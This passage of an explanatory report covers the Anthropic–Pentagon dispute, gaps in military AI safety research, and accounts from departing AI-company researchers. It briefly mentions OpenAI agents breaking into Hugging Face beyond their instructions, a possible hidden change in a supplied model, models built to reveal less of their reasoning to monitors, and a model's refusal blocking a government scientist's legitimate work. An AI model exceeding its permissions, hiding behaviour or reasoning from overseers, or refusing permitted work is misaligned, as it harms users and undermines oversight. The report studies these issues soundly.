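Lin gave the two incidents less weight. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other incident, an executive had asked a software supplier about the operation, but nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to stop it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

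The disagreement about what Anthropic can control matters most for safety research. Lin described Anthropic's limits on military use as "purely contractual". Once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic can't see what officials ask, change the model or switch it off. Katsas, however, thought Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic has no access to an installed model, but it trained that model before delivery and will train the replacement. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle, and argued instead that a new version could contain a hidden change. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before use, and that nobody had explained why those tests would miss a hidden change.

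The Pentagon's technical concern is reasonable, because developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer, and passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a model will behave the same way in every situation. But this applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case for singling out Anthropic therefore depended on distrust of the company rather than on anything specific to its technology.

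### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. According to MeriTalk, the officials argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons later. They also warned that companies couldn't promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation.

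The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court, according to Foretek (2026). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The full court had not yet decided, so the September ruling still applied.

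### The government's case

The best argument for the Pentagon is that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how the armed forces act within the law. Voters can remove a president who uses those powers badly, but not Anthropic's board. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

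Another argument is practical. A commander needs to know in advance what a system will do, and people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Lin regarded this as an offer to be flexible, but a military customer would understandably not want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone during an attack.

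These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but they don't justify telling defence contractors they can't use Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth first did. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's decision is narrower than Hegseth's original order because it lets contractors keep using Claude for other customers.

The argument from democracy is also stronger on surveillance than on autonomous weapons. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it, and a new law would have more legitimacy than a company's terms of service. Elected officials can decide how much risk to accept from an autonomous weapon, but choosing to use Claude doesn't make it reliable. They need accurate technical advice, which a developer may hesitate to give if officials treat it as an attempt to take command.

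### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected both.

OpenAI's principles sound much like Anthropic's two exceptions, but they appear to differ mainly in how far they go beyond existing law. A limit that only repeats existing law adds little to an "any lawful use" clause, though one that also repeats Pentagon policy may restrict officials for as long as they keep that policy. Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses even if government lawyers considered them legal.

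In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's promised "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won business his company was losing, so his description isn't neutral. But his criticism has merit, because outsiders can't tell how much technical safeguards restrict a customer who has a contractual right to every lawful use.

Google's position has changed the most since 2018, when it gave up a contract for analysing drone footage. It now supplies a general-purpose model for classified military work. According to MeriTalk, Michael said that Gemini and OpenAI's models were replacing Claude on classified networks. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so Google's 2026 agreement presumably includes it, though Google may have negotiated safeguards of its own.

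By June the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of uses the company considered dangerous, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from buying a similar model, so one company's restraint may have achieved little, as in the race models.

It is less clear that Anthropic lost money overall. It told Lin that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes an April order in which the judges observed that Anthropic might have benefited financially from refusing. The company's later growth is consistent with that, though it had other causes, including demand for its new models. A developer that sells itself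 as careful may gain customers by refusing a request if complying would embarrass it.

### When a refusal is a defect

A model that refuses to help with dangerous biology may protect the public but also prevent a government scientist from doing legitimate work. The CDC incident seems to have been roughly this kind of conflict. Anthropic resolved it by helping the agency use Claude in a way that suited its work, which made sense because Anthropic and the CDC agreed about the purpose. The dispute over military use was harder to resolve because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which purposes were acceptable.

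The dispute complicates the usual definition of alignment, because designers and users may intend different things. Suppose a developer trains a model not to select human targets without a person's approval, and researchers test it with 100 requests to do so. If it refuses 95, the developer might report a 95% success rate, while a military customer that considered all the requests lawful could report a 95% failure rate from the same data. Better measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the two sides want different behaviour.

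The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives a developer that wants Pentagon contracts a reason to avoid training such refusals into its models. It could put the limits only in its contract, where the customer can see them and negotiate them. That would make the model more predictable, but it would remove a safeguard that might work when officials ignored the contract. Lin found that Claude Gov already relied on the contract for Anthropic's two exceptions, and this arrangement didn't prevent the company's designation.

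Military demand could also help some safety research. The Pentagon wants to know whether a supplier has "surreptitiously" changed how a model behaves, and safety researchers want to find hidden goals that training has produced by accident. The two problems are technically similar, so a method that helps with one might help with the other. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to fund research on hidden behaviour, but less reason to fund research on making a model refuse its own unsafe orders.

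The case is strong evidence that a government will use its buying power and other powers to remove a developer's safety restriction, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens or how other developers respond. Anthropic was unusually outspoken, had poor relations with the administration and could afford to fight in two courts. A smaller company might have accepted the clause before the disagreement became public.

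Lin concluded that the government's actions had discouraged public debate. She cited a brief from 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the actions threatened to "chill" professional discussion of AI's risks. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit judges wrote that Anthropic hadn't shown that its own speech had been chilled during the litigation. We can't tell from the warning or from Anthropic's continued advocacy whether researchers elsewhere abandoned a project or left a restriction out of a model. Researchers could find out by comparing the refusals that developers trained into their military models before and after the designation, but most can't access the classified networks where those models run.

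## Military use as a gap in safety research

Classification is one reason outsiders know so little about the safety of military AI. Another is that most of the documents that set the agenda for safety research leave the subject out.

### What the scope statements cover

The clearest example is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and many universities. One of its two leaders is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on talk of an AI race. The report calls military uses "an important part of AI safety governance" but excludes them "in keeping with its research focus", a phrase that doesn't explain the exclusion.

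More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into eight sections: crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. It has no section on military use of these models, and its scope statement does not explain the omission.

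The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), left out autonomous weapons because it considered them narrow AI, meaning systems trained for one task, and because they were "covered in other fora". Neither reason applies when an intelligence agency uses a general-purpose model such as Claude to analyse foreign communications. An earlier version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), described autonomous weapons as a very small subset of military AI, so a forum that deals only with them would miss most military AI.

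*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the 2025 list of research priorities. It groups them into seven policy areas, which include child safety and AI agents in the economy but not military use. It does recommend testing whether general-purpose vision models could help people misuse autonomous drones. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has a section on security but none devoted to military use.

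The main legal exclusion is Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Act still covers a model sold to both banks and armies when a bank uses it.

Company safety frameworks mostly cover dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes, but the company set its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models in a usage policy and a contract. A framework like this can set out what a developer should do if a model could help build a weapon, but it doesn't specify how often a model may mistranslate intercepted messages before an army should stop relying on it.

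### How engineers decide that a system is safe enough

Engineers have had methods for answering that kind of question since the Cold War. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some safety organisations are replacing these methods with weaker ones under the same names. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the technology industry.

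The traditional process they describe has roughly five steps:

1. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate in return for a technology's benefits.
2. Officials turn that tolerance into a threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act.
3. Engineers work out how a particular system could cause harm in a particular setting.
4. They write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold in that setting.
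5. Testers check that the system matches its specification (verification) and does its job in the conditions where people will use it (validation).

Much of this goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and others should decide which to accept.

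The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and defines thresholds for acceptable risk. Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) are another common way to set such thresholds. A protective system may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed at SIL 1, but only 0.001% to 0.01% of the time at SIL 4, the strictest level.

To show with 95% confidence that an AI system fails less than 10% of the time, a tester needs about 30 independent trials without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.01%, the tester needs about 30,000. The trials must also resemble real use, so good scores on general knowledge questions are poor evidence that a system will identify targets reliably.

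### What AI companies put in its place

Khlaaf and Myers West call the change "safety revisionism". Their main examples concern four terms:

| Term | In safety engineering | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system doesn't harm people, the environment or critical assets | Often, the model pursues the intended goals or lacks dangerous abilities |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets an existing threshold in a defined setting | In Google DeepMind's framework, part of how the company sets the target |
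| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Probing a model for harmful outputs |
| Evaluation | Tests of one application against its own requirements | Often, general benchmarks |

Khlaaf and Myers West think governments have accepted weaker versions of safety testing. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, it tested for general capabilities instead of starting from established defence practice. When the task force ended, it handed over to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", which has published little about its testing methods. They say the UK's AI Security Institute has taken a similar approach.

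They argue that this makes military systems less safe in several ways. An official who reads that a model has a "safety case" may approve it, believing that it has passed the traditional kind. Armed forces also use versions of commercial models, so someone who tampers with public training data could affect a military system. Errors also build up when one system's output feeds another. If a model transcribes 95% of intercepted calls correctly, translates 95% of those correctly, and another system draws the right conclusion from 95% of the translations, the result is right only about 86% of the time.

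The battlefield examples come mostly from press reports about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. In one, an algorithm estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data. It did not account for switched-off phones or children without phones.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, argues that reliability isn't the same as safety. The phone algorithm could have counted active phones perfectly and still misled a commander about how many people a strike would kill.

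### How well the argument holds up

Someone who tests frontier models for dangerous abilities could reply that the traditional methods need a known system in a known setting. A general-purpose model has uses its developer never planned, and capability tests are a way to find them. Khlaaf and Myers West partly accept this. They say such tests can be useful if designed systematically, but can't show that a particular military system is safe.

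The paper is less convincing when it treats loss of control as speculation. A weapon that exceeded its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, would be a hazard in the ordinary engineering sense. A military safety case would therefore need the research on loss of control that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise.

Some safety researchers have also moved closer to their position. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines verification and validation much as engineers do. It recommends that evaluation reports describe the environment and assumptions of each test, and it lists agreed risk thresholds as a priority in every policy area. This reasonably answers the complaint about vocabulary, but the thresholds don't exist yet, and nobody in this group has proposed one for military use.

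The older system was less strict and less democratic than the paper suggests. If everyone in a country of 300 million faced the risk at Starr's upper limit, 30,000 people would die each year. Starr also observed that military organisations give more weight to the welfare of the whole than to the risk to each individual, so this practice didn't begin with AI companies.

The argument's main weakness is its evidence on cause. Khlaaf and Myers West show that companies use the words differently, but they don't identify a military system that officials approved because the new meaning misled them. In the best-documented dispute, over Anthropic's contract, Anthropic argued that its model wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted the restriction on that use removed. Military customers may therefore lower the standard themselves, even when the companies' terminology hasn't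 misled them.

### Export controls and the danger of small models

Economic interests can also affect which military uses governments try to prevent. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. US policy relied heavily on this assumption. President Biden's 2023 order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and export rules restricted the most powerful chips.

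Computing power is convenient to regulate because officials can count chips and license shipments. But Gupta and Reddie say the government never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent. When companies and foreign governments objected to the rules, officials could relax them without having to show that any danger had decreased.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and AI models to most of the world. Within four months, under President Trump, the department said it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on American industry and harm to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

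The official reasons for rescinding the rule were largely economic, which is fair evidence that commercial interests affected the controls. It is weaker evidence that a better definition would have protected the controls, because the new president wanted different policies and could have changed the definition too.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that the controls miss many real weapons. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on computers about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train models to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Models like these fall far below the thresholds in US policy and outside safety reports that cover only general-purpose AI.

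The argument works better for targeting than for cyberattacks. The models whose hacking abilities have recently alarmed governments, such as OpenAI's Astra, came from developers with enormous computing power. Gupta and Reddie claim only that computing power is a poor substitute for testing what a system can do, not that it is irrelevant.

Under one proposal, a system would count as weaponised if someone deliberately uses it, or could immediately use it, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either much easier. Regulators would then test specific tasks. They would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule and a workable way to make it, rather than asking it to describe a nerve agent. For target recognition, they would measure accuracy when sensors are damaged or jammed by an enemy.

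These tests are much closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West want than a general benchmark is. But the definition is very broad. Gupta and Reddie apply it to logistics and intelligence analysis that change the balance between two sides, which could include a lot of ordinary military software. They also want CAISI to design the tests, although the White House has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

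### Who studies military AI

The Pentagon helped fund Gupta and Reddie's work, along with the National Science Foundation and an industry programme at Berkeley. Gupta and Reddie still published a detailed criticism of US policy, so defence money doesn't always prevent unwelcome conclusions.

Defence agencies pay for technical safety research too. DARPA's GARD programme studied how to protect machine learning from inputs designed to cause errors, such as a pattern that makes a camera misidentify an object. It released testing tools and data that anyone can use, but the tests of AI models' cyber abilities that Trump ordered in June 2026 are classified. A Pentagon office tests major weapons under realistic conditions and reports to Congress, but some of its findings are classified.

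Outside researchers can often see the methods used in military AI without learning how well deployed systems perform. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that classified funding could make this worse. Its example is a university laboratory that comes under military secrecy rules and can no longer publish freely or work with foreign colleagues. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't measure how often it happens.

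Diplomats and humanitarian groups focus on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the main talks, held in Geneva under a 1981 weapons convention. An expert group has led the talks since 2017 and met for ten days in 2025. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a suggestion that helped with a dispute over the word "lethal", and its president has called for a binding treaty.

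States in the talks accept that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and support is growing for banning systems that can't comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. But the experts are negotiating definitions and legal duties, and they don't measure how often a model picks the wrong target. A chatbot that ranks targets for an officer to approve may not even count as an autonomous weapon. The UN has begun to discuss military AI more widely, but Bruun and colleagues describe many of these conversations as exploratory.

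### Three explanations for the gap

The division of labour between safety research and arms control explains part of the gap. Arms control specialists had discussed autonomous weapons for a decade, so it made sense for a report on chatbots to leave that subject to them. This doesn't explain why the report also left out general-purpose models that help officers make decisions, because the specialists mostly weren't covering those.

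Nobody outside the armed forces can publish failure rates for the systems the military uses, because outsiders lack access to them. Much of the subject isn't secret, though. Researchers could test how well an open-weight model translates noisy recordings in Arabic, or whether it recognises vehicles in deliberately degraded public satellite images. Safety agendas don't recommend more of this work, which suggests that secrecy isn't the main obstacle.

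The remaining explanation is that companies and states prefer to keep military use out of safety research. Research on preventing terrorists from using AI to make a virus threatens few sales, because no customer openly pays a developer for that help. But armies pay for help with intelligence and targeting, and research might show that they should stop. Bruun and colleagues think that states' technical arguments in the Geneva talks reflect "vested interests" in which weapons a future agreement would cover. Governments that won't discuss their weapons may still cooperate on civilian risks, so leaving out military use could also be a condition for their agreeing to a joint report.

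The history only partly fits the explanation that developers' military sales caused this gap. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early research agenda, left out the danger that AI would help people develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Developers signed their large Pentagon contracts years later, so those sales can't have caused the omission. Biological weapons have since become a central subject of safety research, while military use has not. One would expect this difference if such interests influenced research, but researchers may simply think that an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than military use of AI.

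Drafting records would be the most direct evidence, because they could show who asked for an exclusion and why. Another test will come in 2026, when the mandate of the expert group at the Geneva talks ends. If the group has reached no agreement by then and safety reports still leave autonomous weapons to "other fora", the division of labour will look more like an excuse.

Anthropic's break with the Pentagon may help test the commercial explanation. The company has already lost most of that business, so it risks less by publishing the detailed results behind its doubts about Claude's reliability, though it may still hope to win the contracts back. OpenAI and Google have more to lose, so if commercial interests matter, they are likely to publish less than Anthropic about how their models fail at military tasks.

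## What safety researchers inside the companies report

Employees can see which projects a company refuses to fund and which warnings its managers set aside, which counting published papers doesn't reveal. Several have described what they saw, usually after leaving. Some say their company studied the wrong questions, some that it ignored their findings or warnings, and some that it discouraged them from speaking. Alex Turner, for example, says Google let its staff criticise it fairly freely but took little notice.

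### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on its use. Turner (2026) describes these events briefly in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. His longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), is close to a diary.

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, Turner expected Google to face the same demand. He wrote a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner then used his vacation days to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead of accepting "any lawful use":

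- The contract would rule out choosing targets without human control and profiling people indiscriminately. It would allow uses such as missile defence.
- A review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Google's cloud division, which sells them, would hold two of the seven seats.
- The body could delay a contract by at most ten days.
- Google could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that it had.

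Dean had lunch with Turner on 17 March and didn't take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. On 1 April Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them sent Turner to more junior staff, who seemed excited but said he wouldn't get an answer for months. Turner asked the two senior staff again, pointing out that the Pentagon had given contractors until 8 July, but they didn't reply. On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed.

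Outsiders can check parts of Turner's account. The New York Times reported the petition, the legal brief is public, and Turner has published a general version of the proposal. For the private conversations, readers have only his word, and he tells them in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." His least well-supported claim is that Dean never threatened to resign. He infers this from the lack of binding limits in the contract, but the Pentagon was demanding the same clause from every supplier, so Dean might have made the threat without changing the contract. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, and thinks Google should then have walked away. Dean left in August to start a company, and Turner says no public information connects that decision to the agreement.

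Turner criticised the Pentagon's demands in an internal Google channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he could write directly to the chief executive. He doesn't say that Google silenced him. Senior managers told him not to worry because Google wouldn't sign. He sent several of them a memo explaining why it probably would, and it did. His account is good evidence that Google disregarded a warning, but the warning was about a sale rather than a research finding.

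Turner does connect the sale to safety research. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Google can't do this on a classified military network, and he expects that, by default, nobody with the right training will either. If so, the network would lack a safety measure that Google relies on for its own use of the model, even though a failure could be most dangerous there.

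More than 600 other staff signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified contracts. Axios reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the agreement, though Turner knew of only one besides himself, a director of Android security. But he also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

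OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI in the months before. A Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of both sides.

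Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper arguing that developers should keep models' chains of thought readable. In summer 2026, staff at AI companies discussed efforts to build models that reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue such designs. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt also worked on the investigation, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

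On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned several people, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

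The two sides set out their positions in the Journal's report, in OpenAI's statement of 9 October, and in posts. The statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the posts.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Korbak believes it was for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |
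| Did they leak secrets? | All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company | It found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described, but gives no details |
| Did Signal matter? | Balesni and Korbak say leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls basic security practice | Signal wasn't approved, but its use wasn't the only reason |
| What about an executive's email? | Wang says OpenAI cited repeated access. She says she had asked it to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |
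| What explanation did they get? | Nothing in writing about what they had mishandled | It generally keeps employment matters private |

OpenAI may have legal reasons for its silence, but nobody outside the company can test its denial without details. The researchers know what they did and what OpenAI told them, but they can only infer its motive. Balesni seems to recognise this. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him wished it was just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

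Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He thought OpenAI's initial statement was compatible with anything from a pretext to a breach serious enough that the company had to act. Sceptics of OpenAI point to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Neither disputed dismissal proves what happened in the other. Better evidence would be whether OpenAI kept any employees who broke the same rules but hadn't campaigned on safety. OpenAI may have that information, because it questioned other people in this investigation.

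Commercial interests could have affected safety work here even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. A model's design is a valuable secret and also determines how easily anyone can monitor the model, so a rule that protects the secret limits what safety researchers can discuss with outsiders. Anthropic similarly tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR.

The dismissals could also discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but one would expect such fear if staff can't tell which conversation got someone fired. The atmosphere had apparently been more relaxed before. Korbak had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that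 he was allowed to say so.

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed". OpenAI has since worked with outside evaluators, so it has not so far used the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw, as the researchers feared it would. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. Publishing those rules would be an easy way for OpenAI to reassure its remaining employees.

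### Coxon's warning about competition

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in a post that had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years working on pre-training rather than safety research, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code.

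His account of Anthropic is milder than the post suggests. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considers the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. He believes researchers see the danger but continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

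Coxon's fear about cutting corners is a prediction, and four months is a short time to judge a company. His account of his colleagues' reasoning is more useful. Models of an AI race assume that people inside the companies think this way, and most other evidence that they do comes from executives, who have their own reasons for describing the race as unavoidable. Coxon thinks this reasoning can go too far, and that what he called "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helps to justify pushing ahead.

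Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he said (Fortune, 2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said he believed the company was trying its best.

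Coxon doesn't seem to have spoken out for money. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and he still has equity in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments slowed the industry. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work. He decided against it because even that "felt like being complicit in the race".

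### Three departures in early 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February and warned in his resignation letter that the world was in peril. PC Gamer complained that the letter was vague. It is weak evidence about Anthropic because it doesn't identify any decision he thought was wrong.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told the chatbot very private things, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what they had shared. Her complaint concerns commercial interests more directly than the others do, but it is mostly about what advertising would lead OpenAI to do later.

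Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon agreement. She thought the company hadn't deliberated enough about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Neither she nor Hitzig reported that OpenAI had suppressed a safety finding.

### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI could penalise former employees for criticising it. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company.

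After the Vox report, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements. Former staff may have kept quiet because of the threat, so their earlier silence doesn't show that they were satisfied.

Kokotajlo, who was free to speak, made the most direct allegation about research. He told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This matches the anonymous former employee's account of how OpenAI reviewed papers. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also cited publishing constraints as one reason he left later that year. Three accounts are too few to show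 how often OpenAI blocked papers, but their agreement makes it less likely that the complaint reflects only one person's bad experience.

In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and allow open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan then questioned OpenAI about its protection of whistleblowers.

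California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to someone responsible within the company. It doesn't give them a general right to discuss a model's design with an outside researcher. OpenAI's 2024 concession covered criticism but left its confidentiality rules in place. OpenAI says the three researchers broke those rules.

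### Pacing the Frontier

Many more employees have supported a general request to the government. In July 2026 staff of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,100 signers, and the newsletter The Attack Surface reported 1,224. Wang later counted 1,386, including herself, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people.

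If that is about right, the letter's support extended far beyond a few disaffected researchers. But signing it was much less risky than criticising one's employer. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, so many employees were agreeing with their bosses. The signers were also asking for government action that would affect every company, not just their own. The letter is good evidence that many insiders think development may need to slow down, but it doesn't show whether they feel free to say that their own company has ignored a danger.

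There doesn't seem to be a good published survey of frontier AI staff about pressure from employers or freedom to publish. The Attack Surface reports on interviews with 25 people, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviews were about that risk rather than how employers treat the people who study it, and 25 people are too few to represent the industry. A useful survey would ask whether respondents had dropped a project, changed a paper or kept quiet because of how they expected management to react. It would have to be anonymous and run by someone outside the companies. It would also need a high response rate, because people who fear their employer might be the least likely to reply.

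### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave can speak more freely than those who stay, but they are also more likely to be unhappy, and satisfied employees rarely write at length about why they stay. Former employees' accounts therefore probably make discontent seem more common than it is.

The silence of current staff is hard to interpret. Some have nothing to complain about, while others may fear dismissal or own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down. Kokotajlo and Coxon both gave up equity, which suggests that they meant what they said. It also suggests that colleagues who shared their opinion but had more to lose, or had families to support, might have kept quiet.

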